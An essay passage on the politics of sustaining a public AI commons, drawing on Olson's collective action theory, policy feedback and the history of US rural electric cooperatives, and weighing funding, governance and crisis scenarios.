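Suppose a public model would save 100 million households $20 a year each by forcing four companies to cut their prices. The households would gain $2 billion a year, and the companies would lose $500 million each. A $20 million campaign that raised the chance of defeating the model by ten percentage points would be worth $50 million a year to each company, so any one of them would pay for it even if the other three gave nothing. The households could match the campaign with 20 cents each, but each could keep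 its 20 cents and hope that the others paid.

Public First's larger budget and the success of the campaigns against data centres are both consistent with Olson's argument. Public First's main donors are also few and have a lot at stake. People who live near a proposed data centre expect noise or higher electricity bills, and they are few enough to meet in one room. Future users of a public model live all over the country and don't know how it would benefit them.

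Olson's remedy was selective incentives, which are benefits that only members receive. For example, a computing cooperative could give its members machine time and technical help, and use part of their fees to lobby for the programme. Olson's theory underestimates people who act on principle, since many join environmental or civil rights campaigns with little to gain personally. But a campaign can lose momentum after a year of protests, so it may not outlast a company that can pay lobbyists for decades.

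### How a programme creates its own defenders

Political scientists use the term policy feedback to describe how a policy changes later politics. When a programme gives people something valuable, they come to rely on it and form organisations to protect it. Politicians who want to cut it then face organised opposition that did not exist when it began. Policy feedback could help with the last two commitments, because users of the commons would have a reason to resist the companies and lobby the next government.

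A public programme builds political support best when people can see where the benefit comes from. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler found that 60% of Americans who had claimed a tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social programme. Similarly, if a public subsidy lowered the price of a company's AI service, users might thank the company and never learn that the government had paid.

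American rural electrification is one of the best examples of visible feedback. In 1935 power lines supplied electricity to only about one US farm in ten, but to most city homes. Private utilities saw little profit in stringing miles of wire to reach a few customers. President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) that May with emergency relief money, and in 1936 Congress gave it a legal basis and authorised ten years of loans.

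The REA first hoped to lend mainly to the private utilities. Their representatives replied that very few farms needing electricity for major work still lacked it. Farmers then formed cooperatives, typically paying $5 each to join and electing the board with one vote per member. The REA lent the cooperatives the cost of their lines at low interest and provided engineers and standard designs, which cut construction costs.

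Suppose a line cost $1,000 a mile and served three farms along each mile. Each farm's share would have been $333, more than many could pay at once during the Depression. Spread over 25 years at 3% interest, it would have come to about $19 a year.

Utilities fought the cooperatives in courts and legislatures. Where a cooperative was organising, some utilities built "spite lines" to the most profitable customers, leaving the cooperative with the more remote farms. The cooperatives grew anyway, and in 1942 they founded a national association that lobbied for them. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, nearly four-fifths by 1950 and more than 95% by 1960. Private utilities also connected many farms, partly to keep cooperatives out, so not all of the increase was due to the REA.

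The programme also survived a hostile president. In December 1972 the Nixon administration ended the REA's cheap direct loans. The cooperatives had members in rural districts represented by both parties, and within months Congress restored the lending by law, though at higher interest for most borrowers. Hundreds of the cooperatives still operate.

An AI commons would have a harder time copying this. Power lines last for decades, but AI chips may need replacing after about five years. If farmers had repaid the same loan over five years, they would have paid about $73 a year instead of $19. Farmers also had no electricity before the cooperative offered it, whereas most people can already use a capable chatbot for free. A public AI service's most loyal defenders would be people whom companies serve badly, such as speakers of small languages, researchers who need to examine a model's internals,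 and public offices that can't send their files to a company.

Cooperative ownership doesn't guarantee that members stay in control, either. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group for local ownership, found in 2016 that in most rural electric cooperatives, fewer than a tenth of members voted. When so few members vote, managers or a small local faction can run a cooperative for years without much opposition.

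### Building institutions that can last

Long-term funding would protect the commons from a bad budget year, but it would have to rise with costs. Legislatures could approve several years of funding at a time, lend money that members repay from fees, or set aside income from a tax. NAIRR has none of these protections and depends on an annual vote in Congress. Advance funding still depends on political support. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, but in July 2025 it cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation shut down. A guarantee that no later government could change would also protect a failing project. A five-year settlement with an independent review in the fourth year would give users some security and still let voters change course.

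An independent board with staggered terms and published rules would limit the government's own power. Politicians rarely give up control of something they fund, but they have more reason to do so if they expect their opponents to inherit it. The US now has a Republican president and an incoming Democratic Congress, and either party could control both after 2028, so each party has a reason to prefer a board that the other can't take over. But divided government also makes it harder to pass a law creating one.

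Users would need votes and an organisation of their own, as the electric cooperatives had. Institutions are easier to organise than individuals. A university or city council can pay a membership fee, employ someone to attend meetings, and complain to its representatives when the service gets worse. New York's Empire AI already works partly like this, because its member universities pay for machine time and so have a reason to lobby for the next machine. These institutions could run the commons for themselves, so the charter should reserve seats for people who use the service without belonging to a member.

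Having several suppliers would make it harder for any one of them to raise its price or threaten to leave just before a budget vote. This is feasible for hosting, and for models as long as developers keep publishing weights, but much less so for chips. Suppliers may also become some of the programme's strongest defenders. Their lobbying could save its budget, but they would probably push it to buy more of what they sell, whether or not users needed it.

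The law could also make the commons hard to sell or seize. A charter could require a two-thirds vote of both the members and the legislature to sell its machines, and require the operator to publish model weights before any sale, unless they were too dangerous to release. But a legislature can usually repeal its own laws. In the US, members would be safer if they owned the machines, because the Fifth Amendment would help protect a cooperative's property, just as it could defeat Sanders' share transfer. The amendment would not stop the president from using emergency powers to put defence orders ahead of the members' work.

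### Would a crisis help?

A serious accident, mass job losses or a market crash could make AI a much higher priority for voters. But in an emergency, governments mostly use the agencies and powers they already have, and few of these resemble a commons.

A cyberattack or an escaped model would probably strengthen central control. After the AI incidents of 2026, Washington turned to the NSA and the director of national intelligence. This is reasonable, because responding to an attack requires speed and some secrecy. But emergency powers can outlast the emergency, and a frightened public may not ask who else should have a vote. When 81% of Americans told Verasight that the government should be able to block a risky release, they weren't choosing between a regulator with published rules and a president acting alone.

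Job losses would give many people a strong personal interest in AI policy, and trade unions could organise some of them. But they would need income first. In the three-state poll, about three-quarters of voters supported guaranteed jobs for workers laid off because of AI. A public fund that owned shares, or a higher tax on profits, could pay for benefits directly. Access to a public model would help an unemployed translator much less, unless she could earn a living with it.

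A market crash would both help and hinder a public AI commons. The data-centre votes had already rattled investors, according to Free Press Journal. If AI companies failed, a government could buy their chips and buildings cheaply and hire engineers who would normally be too expensive. But tax revenue would be falling, and voters might not want to spend more on a technology that had just lost them money. The companies would also ask for help. HR NEWS reports that progressive members of the House introduced a resolution in October against any bailout if an AI bubble bursts.

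Even when a rescue gives the government ownership, the government may not keep it. In the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the US took about 80% of the insurer AIG and 61% of General Motors, and it had sold both stakes by the end of 2013. It had bought them to prevent a collapse and had no long-term use for them.

The REA began in an economic crisis too, but Roosevelt's officials had a plan ready and Congress passed a permanent law within about a year. Supporters of an AI commons could likewise prepare by writing a charter, signing up member institutions and working out the cost of the first machines. This would take some money, which California's plan for CalCompute still lacked in May 2026.
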